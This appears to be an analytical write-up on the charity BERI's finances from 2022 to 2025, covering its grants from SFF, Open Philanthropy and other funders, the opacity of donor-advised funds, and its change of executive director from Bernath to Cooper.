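### Three years of accounts

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
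|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.86 million | $3.43 million | $5.80 million |
| 2023 | $7.27 million | $6.95 million | $6.12 million |
| 2024 | $5.76 million | $7.57 million | $4.31 million |

These figures come from BERI's tax returns, which Siviq reproduces up to 2024. BERI files late in the following year.

A charity generally counts a restricted grant as income when the donor commits the money, but counts the spending when it happens. Suppose a donor gives BERI $300,000 in December to employ a researcher for the next three years. BERI would report a $300,000 surplus that year and a $100,000 deficit in each of the following three, though it already had the money.

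BERI had a surplus of $3.43 million in 2022 and a deficit of $1.81 million in 2024. During 2024 its restricted funds fell by $2.00 million while its unrestricted funds rose by $0.19 million, so the whole deficit came out of money for named projects, including the handover to MATS Research. From 2022 through 2024, BERI took in $1.9 million more than it spent.

After Tallinn's large gift in 2017, BERI spent more than it received for three years in a row, and its net assets fell from $7.6 million to $2.0 million.

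Contributions to BERI fell 28% in 2024, to $4.9 million. It began 2025 with $3.4 million in restricted funds. After the last $450,000 for MATS Research, the rest would have covered about nine months of its university programmes at the 2024 rate of spending. Some groups would have run out sooner, because a lab that has used up its own grant can't draw on another lab's.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

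The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants funded mostly by Tallinn. In four rounds from 2023 to 2025, it recommended about $4.3 million for BERI or projects whose money BERI receives.

| Round | For BERI itself | For named projects |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | None | CHAI $631,000; CLTC $522,000 |
| Second half of 2023 | $60,000 | MATS $885,000; MATS London $282,300; Oxford China Policy Lab $265,645; Safe Robotics Laboratory $52,000 |
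| 2024 | $126,000 | Oxford China Policy Lab $219,000; a collaboration listed as "DMIP" $66,000 |
| 2025 | None | Oxford China Policy Lab $719,000; ILINA Program $369,000; CLTC $141,000 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the "S-Process", short for "Simulation Process". According to its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), several "recommenders" each estimate how much good every additional dollar would do for each applicant. A recommender might value the first $50,000 for BERI highly, because it would keep a member of staff, and the next $50,000 much less. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns giving money to whichever applicant they estimate would make the best use of the next dollar. The recommenders discuss the result, change their estimates and run it again. The funders decide how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust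 the final amounts.

An applicant can therefore do well with one enthusiastic panel member, even if the others are indifferent. SFF acknowledges that its recommendations don't represent the group's average opinion. This process probably helps unusual research projects more than it helps BERI, whose payroll and purchasing services are useful to many people but unlikely to make anyone enthusiastic.

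BERI's general support in 2024 fits that guess. None of it came from the six recommenders on the main panel, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). A separate panel of three, the "Freedom Track", gave $85,000, and the other $41,000 came from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's estimates. The main panel's members preferred to spend their share of the money on other applicants, though they may still have seen value in BERI.

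MATS got most of its $885,000 through "speculation grants", which SFF can make before a round finishes. If these exceed the final recommendation, the applicant gets the larger sum. The final recommendations for MATS were only $48,000 from SFF and $297,818 from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme that Tallinn also funded (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

The Oxford China Policy Lab may not receive its full 2025 total, because $239,000 of it is a "matching pledge", which Tallinn pays only if the lab raises money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives examples of matching rates from half a dollar to three dollars for each outside dollar. At those rates, the lab would have to raise between about $80,000 and $478,000 to collect the full pledge. Applicants who accepted such terms got a boost from the algorithm.

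Even without the pledge, the lab and the ILINA Program, a research programme in Nairobi, accounted for most of what SFF recommended through BERI in 2025, as MATS had in 2023.

### Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute

Open Philanthropy's largest grants to BERI in this period were two for MATS in 2023, totaling $3,070,310. It also recommended $70,000 to enlarge BERI's 2024 intake of university groups, a grant that Longterm Wiki dates to October 2023. A $713,000 grant for AI standards followed in February 2024, continuing support that began in April 2022.

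Open Philanthropy also recommended four grants, totalling $451,571 over two years, for BERI's work with Esvelt's group at MIT. It last updated that amount in March 2023, so some of the money was for earlier years.

Good Ventures paid BERI $307,000 in its own name in 2024, according to Grantable. Of this, $237,000 was for MATS and $70,000 for a dataset on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. It is unclear whether the MATS money was an additional grant or part of one that Open Philanthropy had already announced.

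The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, gave BERI $365,000 in 2024 for its collaboration with CHAI. It had also provided $252,000 of the Oxford China Policy Lab's funding in SFF's second 2023 round.

### What donor-advised funds hide

Most of BERI's money comes through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at sponsoring charities. A donor gets the tax deduction when they put money into the account, and later advises the sponsor where to send it. The money legally belongs to the sponsor, so the sponsor reports the grant as its own and need not name the donor who suggested it. The public copy of BERI's own tax return doesn't identify them either, because US law lets public charities leave donors' names out.

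Grantable used grantmakers' tax returns to trace $10.8 million in grants to BERI for 2023 and 2024, out of the $11.8 million in contributions that BERI reported. About 93% of the traced money came through four sponsors: Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Founders Pledge, National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable.

The stated purposes of grants to BERI are often uninformative. Silicon Valley Community Foundation listed "Public Safety" as the purpose of all its grants to BERI. National Philanthropic Trust put its 2023 grants under "human services" and its 2024 grants under "education", though BERI's work had hardly changed.

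Silicon Valley Community Foundation reported $4,807,310 for BERI in 2023. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's two MATS grants from that year leaves exactly $1,737,000. If the grants were unrelated to the foundation's total, the chance of a remainder in whole thousands would be only about one in a thousand. Open Philanthropy's money very probably went through the foundation, and "Public Safety" included housing AI safety trainees in Berkeley.

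Founders Pledge said the $881,000 it sent BERI in 2023 was for MATS London and BERI's collaborations with CHAI and CLTC. All three appear in SFF's 2023 rounds, so the money probably came from Tallinn.

BERI's own donor list can show more than the tax returns. BERI's *Transparency* page explains that the list may name the person who advises a fund instead of the fund's legal owner. But BERI names only donors who have given explicit permission, and combines the rest into one total for each year. Many donors never replied to BERI's request for permission, or BERI never contacted them.

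BERI has four large sponsors but depends on few people for its money. The grants that SFF and Open Philanthropy announced for 2023 and 2024 total almost $7 million, or about three-fifths of BERI's contributions in those years if all of it arrived in time. Some of the remaining anonymous money may have come from the same two sources.

### Money for BERI itself

SFF recommended $186,000 for BERI's general support in the four rounds, about 4% of the total. In 2024 BERI paid Bernath and Cooper a combined $289,963, so three years of SFF's general support would have covered less than eight months of their pay. BERI earned $132,996 from its savings and investments in 2024, more than SFF recommended for its general support that year.

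Open Philanthropy's $70,000 was more flexible than most of its grants. BERI had to spend it on the university programme but could choose which groups to help, a choice it did not have with grants for CHAI or MATS.

BERI probably paid for its core work from several smaller sources, such as service income and the share of project grants that donors allow for administration. Some anonymous gifts may also have been unrestricted. Vanguard Charitable described the $762,650 it sent in 2024 as "for recipient's exempt purpose", which sounds unrestricted, but it used the same words for a gift in 2021, so they may be its standard wording.

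BERI relies on projects to attract donors, which kept its recorded fundraising costs to $4,176 in 2024. The drawback is that donors interested in a project, such as a robotics lab, may overlook the staff who run its payroll.

BERI ended 2024 with $891,498 in unrestricted funds, more than twice its management costs for the year, according to Siviq's figures. That total may include equipment, which BERI can't use to pay salaries. Even if it includes all $385,903 of BERI's equipment, the remaining $505,000 or so would cover more than a year of management costs.

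### From Bernath to Cooper

Bernath advertised for a deputy in July 2022, about nine months before Cooper started.

In *BERI is Hiring*, Cooper broke down how she had spent the previous year. In a 40-hour week, it would come to roughly this:

- 14 hours helping university groups
- 9 hours on general management, including almost daily check-ins with Bernath
- 6 hours on finance
- 3 hours on writing for the public
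- 2 hours on conferences, reading and training
- 5 or 6 hours on everything else, such as personnel matters, fundraising and travel

Cooper had recorded 80 separate pieces of work in the previous two weeks, lasting from one minute to two and a half hours. She estimated that about half of BERI's work was unplanned, including new requests from the groups it supported.

She did more of the accounting than BERI had originally expected because she already had finance experience. She thought a new deputy without it might spend as little as two hours a week on finance. The rest of the accounting would presumably stay with her or go to an outside accountant.

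Cooper succeeded Bernath as executive director, probably in the last seven weeks of 2024. Bernath signed the 2023 tax return as executive director on 11 November 2024, and FAR.AI's profile *Sawyer Bernath* gives 2024 as Bernath's last year in the job. BERI's 2024 return lists both as executive director and Cooper as principal officer. Bernath's full-time base pay was 12% higher in 2024 than in 2023, which also makes a departure early in the year unlikely. Bernath has since become operations director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

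Cooper had begun looking for her replacement as deputy that October, with applications due by 17 November. By her count, this would be only BERI's second core hire in five years. In April 2026 BERI was advertising for a deputy again. It is unclear whether the first search failed, the new deputy left, or BERI wanted a second deputy. If the search failed, Cooper may have run BERI alone for much of 2025, as Bernath had until 2023.

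The 2026 job was bigger. BERI called it "an explicit succession position" and wanted someone who would eventually run the charity. It offered $110,000 to $150,000 for work it compared to five or six roles at a larger organisation, including accounting, legal coordination and compliance across borders. That is a lot to ask of one person. But choosing a successor early makes sense for BERI, because when two people hold most of the knowledge of how dozens of groups get paid, a sudden departure could delay many salaries.

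### The 2024 goals

BERI had ended earlier annual reports with predictions for the following year. In January 2024 it also published goals, to make itself more accountable. A goal commits a charity to trying to do well and lets readers see whether it succeeded, whereas a prediction can prove correct even if the charity has a bad year.

That only works if someone later checks the goals. BERI stopped posting on its blog around the middle of 2024, so it did not review the goals there at the end of the year. It last updated the donor list on its transparency page in July 2025, and the page then had annual reports for 2020 to 2023 but none for 2024. BERI may have reviewed the goals in its next blog post, in 2026, but by then they were more than a year out of date.

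Two plans that BERI published elsewhere can be checked. One was to use $70,000 from Open Philanthropy to take on more university groups in 2024, but BERI's spending on trial collaborations fell by 11% that year. BERI may have taken on more groups that each needed less, or moved successful trial groups into the main programme, where spending rose sharply. The fall doesn't show that the plan failed, but a donor paying for a larger intake wouldn't expect it.

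The other plan was a new website, which was still under development in October 2024. BERI launched it shortly before April 2026.

Cooper had been surprised by how much of her time writing took, since even a short blog post often went through three or four rounds of editing. The blog would understandably suffer when BERI was short of staff. But posts seem to have stopped some months before Bernath left, so the change of director can't fully explain the gap.

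### "Coming Up for Air"

In spring 2026, BERI published "Coming Up for Air", its first post in nearly two years. In a short summary on the EA Forum, BERI reported growing demand for its help and plans for a larger team. It also wrote that "we exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025", but did not specify whether this was money it had received, money it had paid out, or the total value of the grants it was managing.

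BERI probably received the $8.26 million rather than paying it out. In 2024 it paid out $2.5 million in grants, about 60% of it to MATS Research. To pay out $8.26 million the next year, BERI would have had to more than triple its grants just after its largest grantee had left. To receive that much, it would have needed contributions to rise by about two-thirds, which is a big increase, but 2025 was a good year for fundraising in this field. SFF's recommendations rose from $19 million in 2024 to $34 million in 2025 across all applicants, and tripled for BERI and its projects.

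On its home page in 2026, BERI put its programme spending since 2017 at "$33M+". Its tax returns show total spending of $31.2 million by the end of 2024, including overheads. Another $8.26 million in grants would have taken programme spending well past $33 million. BERI had updated at least some of the home page numbers recently, because it also claimed "9+ years" of work there and only turned nine in February 2026, though the spending figure could still be old.

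If the $33 million includes 2025, BERI spent at least $3 million on its programmes that year. This is plausible without MATS, since BERI's other programmes cost $3.9 million in 2024. BERI would then have taken in far more than it spent in 2025, and almost as much as in 2017, when Tallinn's gift helped bring its revenue to $8.28 million.
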